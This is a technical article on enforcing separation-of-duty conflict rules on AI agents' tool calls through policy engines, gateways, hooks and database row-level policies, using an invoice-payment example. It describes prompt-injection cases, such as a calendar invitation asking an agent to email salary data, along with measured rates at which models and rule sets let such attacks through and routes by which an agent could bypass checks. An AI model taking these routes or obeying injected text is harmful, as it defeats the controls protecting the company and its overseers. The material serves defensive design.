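# Checking separation-of-duty rules on every AI agent tool call with a policy engine

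## What it means to check separation of duty on a tool call

Separation of duty requires different parties to perform two or more steps of a sensitive process. For instance, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice must not also release the payment. Companies have long applied this rule to their employees. It also has to cover AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent can hold the same permissions as the clerk it works for. One way to apply the rule is to pause each of the agent's actions before it takes effect and check it with a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules to determine whether the action is allowed.

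### Why organisations split duties

Separation of duty comes from accounting. A business that lets one employee record what it owes, approve the bill and write the cheque will struggle to notice when that employee pays an invented supplier. If two people share these steps, each sees some of the other's work, and a fraud needs both of them to take part. The second person may also catch an honest mistake. A familiar example is a cheque that needs two signatures.

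In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought this practice into computer security. Military work in the field was then mostly about keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about keeping their records correct, and did so by letting employees change data only through approved procedures and by preventing any one employee from performing every step of a transaction. In their example of a purchase, different people order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Their paper led to a workshop that October. Participants there began work on a model of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

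Separation of duty is now a standard security control. NIST, the US standards institute, lists it as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so two people acting together can still defeat the control. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider all of them when it writes the policy. This applies to agents because a single agent may reach the vendor database, the invoice system and the bank.

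### How a tool call reaches a policy engine

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool is a named operation, such as a database query or a payment, that a developer has described to the model. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run the operation with given arguments. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then writes another call or finishes. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in similar terms and calls the resulting sequence of messages, calls and results a trace.

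In conventional distributed software, the code determines the possible sequences of calls, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent instead works out its sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. A reviewer therefore cannot approve the sequence beforehand, so the check has to happen while the agent works.

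Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) has three kinds of participant: hosts, the applications containing the model; clients, the connectors inside the host; and servers, which offer the tools. A company can put a tool gateway, a proxy that every call has to cross, between clients and servers. According to the release announcement for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool's name now travels in an HTTP header, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message. The arguments stay in the body, so the gateway has to read the body to identify which payment an agent is trying to release.

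Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested the simpler alternative of telling the model the rule and trusting it to comply. Three models from different families each received a system prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, then ruled on each of 150 cases five times. Overall, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only between 48.7% and 71.3% of the time. The cases involved operations such as file deletions and registry writes, so the 78.1% figure probably does not apply to invoices. The inconsistency is the more general problem, because an auditor can hardly accept a control that refuses an action on one run and permits it on the next.

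The alternative is to make the decision outside the model. Security engineers divide this job between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts the tool call, requests a decision and enforces that decision. A policy decision point, whose software is usually called a policy engine, evaluates the policy and returns the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardised the messages between the two.

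An example makes the exchange concrete. Alice works in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills. Her agent has four tools: create_vendor, enter_invoice, approve_invoice and release_payment. Invoice INV-7 is for 48,000 dollars, and the agent's model has just written a call to release_payment for it. The gateway, acting as the enforcement point, holds the call. It establishes which agent is calling from the agent's credentials, ignoring anything the model may have written about itself, and sends the decision point a request such as this:

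```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "ap-agent-1",
               "properties": {"acts_for": "alice"}},
  "action":   {"name": "release_payment"},
  "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "INV-7",
               "properties": {"amount_usd": 48000}},
  "context":  {"session": "s-204"}
}
```

The subject, which many systems call the principal, is whoever is trying to act. The action is the operation, the resource is the thing it affects, and the context holds the circumstances, here the agent run that the call belongs to. The policy engine returns true or false, sometimes with extra information such as an obligation (an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out) or the reason for a refusal. If the answer is true, the gateway forwards the call to the payment system and passes the result to the model. If it is false, the gateway blocks the call and sends the model a refusal.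 The model may then try something else, which produces a new call and a new request.

Two general-purpose engines recur in work on agents. Cedar is a policy language with an evaluation engine that answers each request with allow or deny and lists the policies that determined the answer. Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine with policies written in Rego, and it can return structured data as well as a yes or no. Both evaluate a request using only the facts available to them. According to Cedar's documentation, the application is responsible for gathering everything relevant about the principal, the resource and the context. Open Policy Agent evaluates the input that arrives with the query against its policies and any data an operator has loaded. If nobody has supplied the fact that Alice entered INV-7, neither engine can take it into account, however well the policy is written.

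### One invoice and three versions of the rule

"Alice must not both enter and pay an invoice" sounds like a single rule. It is not quite, and the ambiguity is old: Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found no single accepted meaning of separation of duty in the research they reviewed. For Alice's agent, a company could write any of these:

- The permission rule: no agent may hold both enter_invoice and release_payment.
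- The session rule: no session may use both tools. A session is one bounded run of an agent on a task.
- The invoice rule: no responsible human may do both on the same invoice. The responsible human is the person on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the company attributes its actions.

Each separation-of-duty rule is a conflict rule, which states that the same party may not perform two named duties. A rule's scope can be the permissions an agent holds, the actions within a session, or the actions on one business object. Access-control researchers call a limit on permissions *static* separation of duty and a limit on what people do while working *dynamic* separation of duty.

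Alice's agent breaks the permission rule before it makes any calls, because it holds all four tools. To comply, the company would have to replace it with two agents, one for entering invoices and one for payments. The last of the four sequences below assumes the company has done this. Bob is Alice's colleague. The answers under the session and invoice rules are for the call that releases the money.

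| Calls | Permission rule | Session rule | Invoice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent enters INV-7 and releases payment for it in the same session | Broken from the start | Refuse | Refuse |
| Alice's agent enters INV-7, then in the same session releases payment for INV-6, which Bob entered last week | Broken from the start | Refuse | Allow |
| Alice's agent enters INV-7 on Monday and releases payment for it on Tuesday, in a new session | Broken from the start | Allow | Refuse |
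| Alice's entry agent enters INV-7; her payment agent releases payment for it in a session of its own | Satisfied | Allow | Refuse |

The session rule blocks some payments it should allow and allows some it should block. It blocks the payment for INV-6, although Alice had no hand in entering that invoice, and it lets her agent pay INV-7 as long as the agent waits for a new session. Someone also has to define a session. MCP used to supply a session identifier, but the July 2026 version removed it. The maintainers suggest that a server that needs to remember something between calls should issue a handle for the model to pass back as an argument. Such a handle is a weak basis for a conflict rule, because an agent that asked for a new one after entering the invoice would appear to be in a new session.

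The permission rule fails on the final sequence, where two agents satisfy it even though both act for Alice. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". A company could catch this sequence by tightening the rule to cover all of Alice's agents together. But that would also bar Alice from ever releasing payment for an invoice that Bob entered, and a department of two or three people may soon have nobody left who can release payments. The advantage of the permission rule is that an administrator can check it against a list of grants before any agent runs, without knowing anything about past invoices.

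The invoice rule comes closest to what the accountants wanted, and it is the hardest to enforce. If Bob instead of Alice had entered INV-7 on Monday, Tuesday's request in the third sequence would be identical, but the rule would allow the payment instead of refusing it. A policy that reads only the request gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Under the rule, human *h* may release payment for invoice *i* only if the action history *H* has no entry (*h*, enter, *i*). *H* is a trusted record of who did what to which object, kept outside the agent's control. It is not part of the call, so somebody has to add the missing fact from it, for example as an "entered_by" property on the invoice. An agent that could fill in this property itself could write "bob" to get the payment allowed.

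A spending limit is easier to check. To enforce a limit of 25,000 dollars, the engine needs only the payment amount in the request, here 48,000 dollars. Kekatos and colleagues call such rules action-local and distinguish them from history-dependent rules, which rely on data from earlier in the trace. The distinction also applies outside finance. In a *ToolGuardian* (2026) case study, an agent reads sensitive database records and then updates a project on GitHub, an external service. The system permits each call on its own but denies a workflow that combines them. *ActGov* (2026) describes an enforcement layer between the model and its tools that fills in a record of each call's execution context before evaluating the policy.

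Kekatos and colleagues also tested rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, through a monitoring program. The records contained no approvals, so the rules could only flag every action of a risky type. On the banking tasks, they fired on 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The second figure is rough because the harmless sample was small, with 123 runs across four kinds of task. A rule about who entered an invoice would fail in the same way, because without that record the engine has no basis for deciding whether to allow Alice's payment.

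## Turning a company's conflict matrix into rules on tool calls

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is the software that holds a company's purchasing, invoices, payroll and accounts. A company that runs one probably already has a list of duties that one person may not combine, such as entering an invoice and paying it. The list can be a matrix, with the same duties down the side and across the top and a mark where two conflict. Its entries refer to employees' screens and roles, so someone has to translate them into tools and arguments before a policy engine can check an agent's tool calls against them.

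### How SAP and Oracle store the conflicts

SAP Access Control, which analyses employees' access to business software, stores conflicts in layers. According to SAP's *Building a Rule Set*, a rule set is a collection of access risks, each assigned to a business process. A separation-of-duty risk combines two or more conflicting functions, and a function is a group of actions and permissions. An action is typically a transaction code, the short code that opens a screen in SAP. Permissions limit what the user can do on that screen, for instance by letting them display a record but not change it.

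One of SAP's example risks is that a user can both maintain supplier records and start payment runs. The risk combines two functions, "Maintain Vendor Master Data" and "Process Vendor Invoices". The second name suggests entering bills rather than paying them, so anyone turning this risk into a rule for an agent should check which actions that function contains.

The software expands each risk into rules, one for every combination of conflicting actions. In SAP's example, a risk with three functions, containing 21, 46 and 34 actions, applies to three systems and becomes 21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules. The limit for a single risk is 1,679,615 rules. Because one risk can produce so many rules, people write the conflicts between functions and the software generates the combinations.

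Published figures for the size of a standard rule set are rough. Frank Rambo, a manager at SAP, wrote in Mastering SAP, a publication for SAP specialists, that the set delivered with the older release 5.3 held "several hundred risks". A user who asked for the full list on SAP Community (2022) was told to activate the rule sets in a running system. SAP intends the set as a template for each customer to adapt.

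Oracle's equivalent is Advanced Access Controls. *Using Advanced Controls* (Christie, 2026) describes its basic unit, the access model, as a set of filters. Each filter finds the users who hold a given access point (a role or privilege) or any access point in an entitlement (a named group of access points). Filters stacked vertically combine with AND, and filters side by side combine with OR, so a model with "Create Payments" above "Create Purchase Orders" returns the users who can do both. In 2019 Oracle advertised a library of more than 6,000 entitlements and access points from which rules can be built. The Paypers' *Oracle unveils AI-driven risk management solution* puts the number of ready-made rules at more than 100.

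The two designs line up with each other, and roughly with what an agent needs:

| SAP | Oracle | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access risk | Access model | Conflict rule |
| Function | Entitlement | Duty |
| Action | Access point | Tool |
| Permission | Access point or condition filter | Argument pattern |

### What a user could do and what a user did

Both libraries mainly test access, meaning they flag people who *could* perform two conflicting duties, whether or not they ever have. A single predefined role can give someone that access. Oracle's *Accounts Payable Supervisor (Job Role)* describes one that covers invoice processing, payment creation and the management of suppliers' bank accounts. An agent running under that role would fail an access test before it made any tool call.

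An access test happens before any agent runs and also covers routes that no agent gateway guards, such as an employee logging in directly. However, it can raise false alarms, as in Christie's example of a user who has only read access to one side of a conflict. The test also cannot distinguish a clerk who pays other people's invoices from one who pays her own.

Both vendors also have tools that examine what people did. In release 5.3, SAP's tool raised an alert whenever someone ran two conflicting transactions, even if they edited nothing, as Jayne Gibbon, a director at SAP, wrote in Mastering SAP. Release 10 added a check on the user's permissions, which removed the alerts for people who could only display records. But the alert still did not show what the user had changed, according to Mastering SAP's *Enhanced Alerts in SAP Access Control 10.x*. It also did not compare the objects involved,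 so ordering goods one day and recording the receipt of a separate order the next would trigger an alert, according to a post on SAP Community.

Oracle's transaction models, which search completed transactions, come closer to the invoice rule. One looks for invoices that the same user created and approved, and another looks for invoices whose approver also created the payment. Oracle's *Revised Models in Content Library* reports a correction to both. They had included the user who last updated a record, but approving an invoice can count as an update, so someone who only approved an invoice could appear to have performed both actions. A check on an agent's tool calls also needs to use the right field to identify who entered an invoice.

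These activity tests find the conflict afterwards, when the money may be gone. A policy engine can apply the same kind of test before the call runs, but it misses activity outside the gateway. If Alice enters INV-7 on an ERP screen herself and her agent then pays it, a history built only from tool calls will contain no entry by Alice. The policy engine also won't detect dangerous access that nobody has used yet. A company therefore has good reason to keep running the ERP access analysis on both employees' and agents' accounts after adding the runtime check.

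### Porting the matrix to Alice's agent

The first step is to list the duties in business terms. Alice's agent has four: maintain supplier, enter invoice, approve invoice and release payment. If the company uses SAP, the functions in its rule set are a good first draft of the list.

The next step is to map every tool to a duty, taking arguments into account where they change what the tool does, and to record the object each call affects. Here the mapping is one to one. create_vendor maintains a supplier, enter_invoice enters an invoice, approve_invoice approves one, and release_payment releases a payment. By default, the policy engine should refuse any call that matches no entry in the mapping, including calls to new tools that nobody has mapped yet.

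Then carry over the conflicts. Suppose the company's matrix has four, each with the object on which the two duties must meet:

| | Enter invoice | Approve invoice | Release payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain supplier | No conflict | No conflict | Conflict, same supplier |
| Enter invoice | | Conflict, same invoice | Conflict, same invoice |
| Approve invoice | | | Conflict, same invoice |

Another company might also forbid the clerk who created a supplier from entering that supplier's invoices. Whoever turns the matrix into rules should copy such choices from it and leave any improvements to the people who own it.

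The company usually has to decide the scope of each conflict afresh, because an access library doesn't need to identify the invoice involved. Under permission scope, the company would need at least three agents, since entering, approving and releasing all conflict with one another. Either the entry agent or the approval agent could also have the supplier tool. For access tests, Oracle offers an intermediate scope that counts a conflict only if both privileges apply within the same business unit.

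Session and object scope are easiest to compare on a log. The invented log below lists nine calls by Alice's agent over two days, with one session a day. Bob entered INV-5, INV-6 and INV-8, and Carol, a third colleague, approved INV-5 and INV-8. V-12 is the new supplier from Monday's first call. The answers are what the policy engine would have returned under each scope, assuming every call went through at the time and so belongs in the history.

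| Call | Session scope | Object scope |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: create supplier V-12 | Allow | Allow |
| Monday: enter INV-7 | Allow | Allow |
| Monday: approve INV-7 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Monday: approve INV-6 | Refuse | Allow |
| Monday: release payment for INV-5 | Refuse | Allow |
| Tuesday: release payment for INV-7 | Allow | Refuse |
| Tuesday: release payment for INV-6 | Allow | Refuse |
| Tuesday: release payment for INV-8, from V-12 | Allow | Refuse |
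| Tuesday: enter INV-9 | Refuse | Allow |

Each scope refuses four of the nine calls, but the only call both refuse is the attempt to approve INV-7 straight after entering it. Session scope also refuses three calls in which nobody is acting on their own work, and it allows three payments that the matrix forbids. A report giving only the number of refusals would make the two scopes look equivalent.

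The payment for INV-8 needs more information than the others. Alice never touched that invoice, but she created the supplier it pays. The release_payment call includes the invoice but not the supplier, so something has to look up the supplier before the engine can check whether Alice created it. Suppliers also last for years, whereas an invoice closes once the company has paid it. Without a time limit, Alice could never pay a supplier she had set up. A company may prefer to end the conflict after, say, 90 days and an independent review of the supplier's bank details.

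Under this matrix, every invoice needs one person to enter it, another to approve it and a third to release the money, so a department of two cannot pay any invoices without an exception. Oracle acknowledges in its data sheet that short-staffed units often have to grant wider access, and suggests granting it for a limited time while someone monitors the transactions. Such monitoring is a compensating control, which gives someone a chance to notice abuse but does not prevent the conflict. In SAP's version, each compensating control has an approver and a monitor, who must run a given report at a set interval. Rambo advised using these controls only as a last resort, because a company can diligently run only so many reports.

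For an agent, an exception should name the conflict, the people, the objects, an expiry date and the monitor. For example, while Bob is on leave, Alice might both approve and release payments under 1,000 dollars until the end of the month, provided Carol reviews them daily. Someone also has to check that Carol does these reviews. Gibbon noted that in SAP's release 5.3, the reminder about an overdue report worked only if the monitor had already run the report once, so no reminder was sent if the monitor had never run it.

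The last step is to test the rules on past transactions. Oracle separates a model, which returns temporary results for trying out a rule, from a control, which creates lasting incidents for someone to investigate. A company can try out its own rules by replaying last quarter's payments through the policy engine without blocking anything. Most of those payments will have come from employees using ERP screens, so the replay must map transaction codes to duties as well as tools to duties. Accountants then sort the refusals into real conflicts and false alarms.

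An empty result needs investigation too. SAP has a support note, *Access Risk Analysis returns no results for a specific risk*, for cases where the analysis reports nothing even though users plainly hold conflicting access. Testers can catch a rule that never fires by including one known violation of every conflict in the test data. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing company agents, proposes replaying an action after a change in authority, evidence, policy or state. For Tuesday's payment of INV-6, which Bob entered and Alice approved, the tester would change the recorded approver from Alice to Carol and confirm that the engine now allows the payment.

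### Where the mapping goes wrong

Each of the four tools above matches a single duty, but many business systems offer a more general tool, such as update_record, which takes a table, a record and new values. Depending on those arguments, it can change a supplier's bank account, correct an invoice, mark the invoice as approved or release the payment. If the mapping puts the whole tool under "enter invoice", the agent can use it to approve invoices without being detected. Listing it under all four duties would make every call conflict with itself, so the tool would be unusable.

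Mapping calls to duties, instead of mapping tools, solves this problem. Let *D*(*c*) be the set of duties that call *c* performs, given its arguments. The engine refuses *c* if any duty in *D*(*c*) conflicts with a duty the same party has already performed within the rule's scope, or with another duty in *D*(*c*). The second test is needed when a single update both changes an invoice's amount and approves the invoice. Sure assigns this mapping to a tool broker that classifies each action and validates its parameters. Replacing update_record with several narrow tools is simpler where the company controls the server. Shell and SQL tools almost have to be replaced this way, because their arguments are programs.

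An agent may also be able to perform a duty through a tool that nobody mapped to it. Suppose the agent has an import_file tool for loading price lists, and the ERP system accepts payment batches through the same import. The agent could then pay INV-7 by importing a spreadsheet, even if all four conflict rules are correct. Refusing unmapped calls helps only if import_file is missing from the mapping. If someone mapped it only to "update prices", the policy engine will allow the payment. Whoever writes the mapping therefore also has to start from the duty, listing every way the ERP system can release money and then finding the tools that can trigger each one.

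Categories that are too coarse can make ordinary work look like a conflict. One customer complained to SAP that several standard risks included FBL5N, a transaction that only displays data. The same mistake in the invoice example would be to count looking up an invoice as entering it. Coarse categories can also hide conflicts. If entering and approving an invoice both counted as "write", a rule separating them would forbid one "write" after another. The company would have to drop the rule or stop the agent from entering two invoices in a row.

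### How many rules it takes

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that refuses a tool call if it would complete a prohibited combination of action classes within a session. Muruaga compares writing these combinations to writing separation-of-duty constraints. To write them, a company sorts each tool into exactly one action class, lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, finds the shortest sequence of actions that produces each outcome, and checks that every listed outcome has a rule. Most rules prohibit a pair of classes, but some prohibit longer sequences to catch outcomes that no single pair would, such as reading data, writing it somewhere else and then sending it to a colleague.

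The table gives the counts for six sets of benchmark tasks. Workspace, Banking, Travel and Slack belong to AgentDojo; InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench are separate collections of attacks. With *n* classes, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs.

| Domain | Tools | Action classes | Possible pairs | Prohibited pairs | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 32 | 8 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
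| Banking | 13 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Travel | 28 | 7 | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| Slack | 11 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | Not given | 9 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | Not given | 7 | 21 | 9 | 0 |

Each domain needed 3 to 9 prohibited pairs and 0 to 8 longer sequences. The number of tools made little difference to the number of pairs. Travel has more than twice as many tools as Slack, but both have three pairs. This fits the SAP design, in which one risk written by hand can generate 98,532 rules.

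The figures probably understate the work in a real company. They count rules rather than hours, and they leave out the classifier that Muruaga had to configure for each AgentDojo domain to assign tools to classes. The domains are also synthetic. Most of the prohibited outcomes concern stolen data or unwanted changes, and none involves an invoice passing between departments. Muruaga also concedes that different security teams might choose different classes and write different rules.

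In 609 AgentDojo runs with a malicious call inserted, 18 attacks got through. Fourteen succeeded because the attack and the legitimate task both fell into the "write" class. Twelve of these created calendar events and two changed scheduled bank transactions. The other four attacks deleted files after reading, and succeeded because nobody had prohibited combining read and delete.

Those four deletions happened in the Workspace domain, where Muruaga reports a coverage score of 1.0, meaning every listed outcome had its rules. The score measures the rules against Muruaga's own list, so it can't detect outcomes missing from that list. A company porting a conflict matrix has the same problem if the matrix has a gap, and a single gap can let many attacks through. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent rules, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%.

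In Agent Security Bench, by contrast, two kinds of tool that exported data passed the check because the benchmark's classifier had labelled them "write" instead of "send external". The prohibited list already included the pair that would have stopped them, reading followed by sending outside, so the fix was to correct the two labels rather than add more conflicts.

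## Making every action pass through the check

Even correct conflict rules can't stop a payment that never reaches the policy engine. If Alice's agent can write directly to the ERP system's database, it can pay INV-7 without calling release_payment, so neither the gateway nor the engine can block the payment. Security engineers call a system's protection *complete mediation* when no protected effect can occur without passing through the enforcement point. This depends on the engine, the network, the passwords and tokens the agent can reach, and every tool it can call.

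MCP has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a tool runs, as Microsoft noted when it introduced its own enforcement toolkit for agents in April 2026. Each company has to choose where to put the check and then block any route to the tools that bypasses it.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not a check

Putting a rule in the system prompt takes the least work, but then the same model proposes the call and decides whether to allow it, and no other component can stop the call if that decision is wrong. In Jing's prompt experiment, the three models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and 94.7% when the case disguised the operation. They often changed their answer when they were given the same case again, even at temperature zero, which should make their output as repeatable as possible.

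Jing counted a reply that asked for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent running alone would grant its own request, even though a model that asked had done what the prompt required. The 78.1% is therefore the share of dangerous operations that the model did not refuse outright, and the share it would have run without asking is lower. One model never refused anything and treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation. The other two asked for confirmation even on harmless tasks, in 28.0% and 62.7% of calls.

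Microsoft reported a much lower violation rate of 26.67% for prompt-only rules in an internal test with 60 prompts. Neither figure predicts how often a model would let Alice pay her own invoice. Whatever the rate, the prompt alone isn't enough, because text in an invoice could lead a model to break the rule even if it had followed the rule in every test, and nothing would then block the payment. Including the rule in the prompt can still be useful, because the model may then make fewer payment calls that the engine will refuse.

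### Four places to intercept a call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares six positions for an enforcement point. It finds that moving the check away from the model and closer to the data gives it more power to stop an action but less information about the task. Alice's agent has four practical choices.

| Place | Information available | Who could change or avoid it | What happens when it fails |
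|---|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent process | Tool, arguments, session | Anyone who can edit the agent's settings; other code in the same process | Often lets the call through |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Tool, arguments, agent, and the responsible human if the credentials identify one | Gateway administrators; an agent with another network route or its own credentials | Blocks the call, if set up to do so |
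| Tool server | Arguments and the current business record | The server's developers; anyone who reaches the application another way | Depends on the server's code |
| Application or database | The current record and changes from every source, but often only an account name | Application and database administrators | Normally rejects the change |

A hook is a program that the agent software runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists such hooks in production in OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI. The agent software runs the hook regardless of what the model writes, so if a malicious document persuades the model to request a payment, the hook still runs on that request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code gives the hook the tool's name and arguments, and also runs it when a subagent (an agent started by the main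 one) calls a tool.

A hook is weak because it runs alongside the software it is supposed to restrict. A Claude Code user can turn off ordinary hooks with one setting, although an administrator can install managed hooks that users cannot disable. Other code in the process may also be able to interfere with the check. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy monitor with a formally verified core, but its boundary inside the Python process does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Verifying the monitor's decisions is little help if other code can call the tool without going through the monitor.

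A failed hook can also let a tool call through. By default, if a Claude Code hook crashes or times out, the call continues to the normal permission process. A hook blocks the call by exiting with code 2, whereas code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, lets it continue. A typo in the hook's file path can therefore disable a payment control without stopping the agent. Since version 2.1.295, administrators can configure hooks so that a failure blocks the call. Microsoft's toolkit, which also runs inside the application, blocks actions when policy evaluation produces an error. But it allows everything if nobody has loaded a policy, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed", according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*.

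A gateway runs as a separate service, so code in the agent's process cannot rewrite it. It is effective only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools. In *Mandato* (2026), the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a certificate, so an agent that finds a server's address still cannot get a session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents running on Kubernetes (software that manages programs in containers), adds network rules that limit where the agent can connect.

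*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a tool may remain callable after it is removed from the list the model receives, so its execution path still needs a check. In that design, the platform supplies the agent's identity, so an agent can't get a more permissive policy by naming a different identity in the call's arguments.

The gateway should refuse a call whenever it cannot get a decision from the policy engine. Muruaga describes a gateway that also refuses when it cannot write its evidence to the log. If the engine fails on the day supplier payments are due, every agent payment stops. Staff will probably then release payments by hand on an ERP screen, so that emergency route needs its own separation-of-duty check.

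A company has to test this behaviour. Jing deliberately broke parts of a system, for instance by removing the policy file or making the log unwritable, and the system refused the action in only 87.5% of these cases. A programming error that made the system reject every request of two kinds was harder to notice, because the system looked stricter when part of it had stopped working.

The tool server can fill in facts that the call leaves out. For INV-8, it can look up the supplier, V-12, and find that Alice created it. A check at the server covers every agent that uses it, whichever gateway the agent comes through. However, the credential that reaches the server may have lost part of the original rule. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a token that records only "may send mail", and the mail service correctly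 accepts the token for a message to somebody else.

They require that the controls allow nothing the policy forbids, which they write as α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧. Here *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow. α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. For the invoice rule, *P* lets Alice pay only invoices that other people entered. A token that carries only the permission "may release payments" also lets her pay INV-7, which she entered herself, so it violates the requirement unless the server or the database compares the payer with the person who entered the invoice.

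A tool server's behaviour can also change after the company approves the server. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and rejects or quarantines the server if the description changes. This check would miss a code change that leaves the description the same. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an effect contract, which lists the data the tool may read or send and the changes it may make. The enforcement point would compare the contract with the policy. Someone would still have to update the contract when the code changes.

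The application and its database process the payment, so a check there also covers file imports, employees using ERP screens, and agents that nobody connected to the gateway. This check usually falls short when all agents share one account, because the database then cannot distinguish Alice's agent from Bob's. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists this as a common mistake and recommends passing the user's identity with each call, so that the services behind the gateway can apply that user's permissions.

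Surapani and colleagues compare how checks at several of these positions would handle one request. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside mail or allow this message. A check in the agent's runtime could connect the message with the invitation, but it could not stop a call that reached the email service by another route.

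Separation of duty is better suited to a check near the data than that example is. The decision depends on who entered INV-7, which the ERP system already records, and not on what the model was reading. The gateway is still worth keeping because it can stop the call earlier, request an approval and return the reason for a refusal to the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* deliberately enforces some rules both at a gateway, which has more context, and at the cluster's API server, which the agent cannot bypass. In Alice's case, the gateway would enforce the full set of conflict rules, and the database would enforce at least the rule against paying one's own invoice.

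### Tools that accept a program

All of this assumes that the enforcement point can work out what a call does. It usually can for release_payment. A tool such as run_shell, execute_sql or run_code takes a program as its argument, and the tool's name gives no clue to the duty involved. Here is part of the request that a gateway might send to the policy engine:

```json
{
  "action":   {"name": "execute_sql"},
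  "resource": {"type": "database", "id": "erp"},
  "context":  {"statement":
    "UPDATE invoices SET status = 'approved' WHERE id = 'INV-7';
     INSERT INTO payments (invoice_id) VALUES ('INV-7');"}
}
```

This single call approves INV-7 and pays it. A policy that allows execute_sql therefore allows both conflicting actions at once. A history that records only "Alice's agent ran execute_sql" will not help check later calls either, because it doesn't include the approval or the payment.

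The engine needs *D*(*c*), the set of duties that call *c* performs. A person can work it out from the statement above. Software can do the same for simple statements, but SQL can also start stored procedures, which may change other tables. For run_code, the problem can't be solved in general, because no program can determine for every other program what it will do when it runs. Searching the text for forbidden words fails because the same effect can be written in many ways. If the engine can't determine *D*(*c*), the cautious assumption is that the call performs every duty. The engine then has to refuse the call because it combines duties that must be kept separate.

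Some agents do need a shell, especially those that write software. *CARE* (2026) checks shell commands before they run. It puts each command into a standard form, gathers evidence about what the command would affect, and settles the clear cases with fixed rules. A language model judges the rest. That may be a reasonable compromise for a coding agent, but it leaves the hardest cases to the kind of component that gave Jing inconsistent answers. An agent that handles payments can refuse unclear commands instead.

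### Replacing or confining free text

The most direct remedy is to offer typed operations, a fixed list of actions whose arguments have set types and limits. Alice's four tools already work this way. Surapani and colleagues recommend similar distinctions elsewhere, such as treating drafting an email separately from sending it, or reading totals separately from reading sensitive columns. Typed operations make the agent less flexible, because a developer has to add one whenever the agent needs to do something new. If Alice mainly wants free-form SQL to answer questions about spending, the company can give her agent a read-only account on a copy of the data and keep typed operations for changes.

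Stored procedures, which are small programs that the database keeps and runs on request, apply the same idea inside the database. The company can let the agent's account run a release_payment procedure without letting it write to the payments table. The procedure takes an invoice number, looks up the amount and supplier itself, compares the people involved and then records the payment. This makes free-text SQL much less dangerous, because the account can change payments only through the procedure. The procedure has to be narrow, though, because one that accepts a table name and arbitrary new values would allow the same unchecked changes as execute_sql.

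Database roles decide which tables an account may read or change. They can enforce a permission rule, for example by giving the invoice-entry agent no right to add payments, but they cannot enforce the invoice rule, under which Alice may pay some invoices and not others. Row-level rules can, because they test the individual record. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rule could look like this:

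```sql
CREATE POLICY different_people ON payments
  AS RESTRICTIVE FOR INSERT
  WITH CHECK (EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM invoices i
    WHERE i.id = payments.invoice_id
      AND i.entered_by  <> current_user
      AND i.approved_by <> current_user));
```

The database now accepts a new payment only if the current user neither entered nor approved the invoice. If the approval in the earlier execute_sql call records Alice as the approver, the payment insertion that follows fails, even though the gateway could not determine what the call contained. A payment for an invoice with no recorded approver also fails, because comparing a missing value with Alice's name does not evaluate to true.

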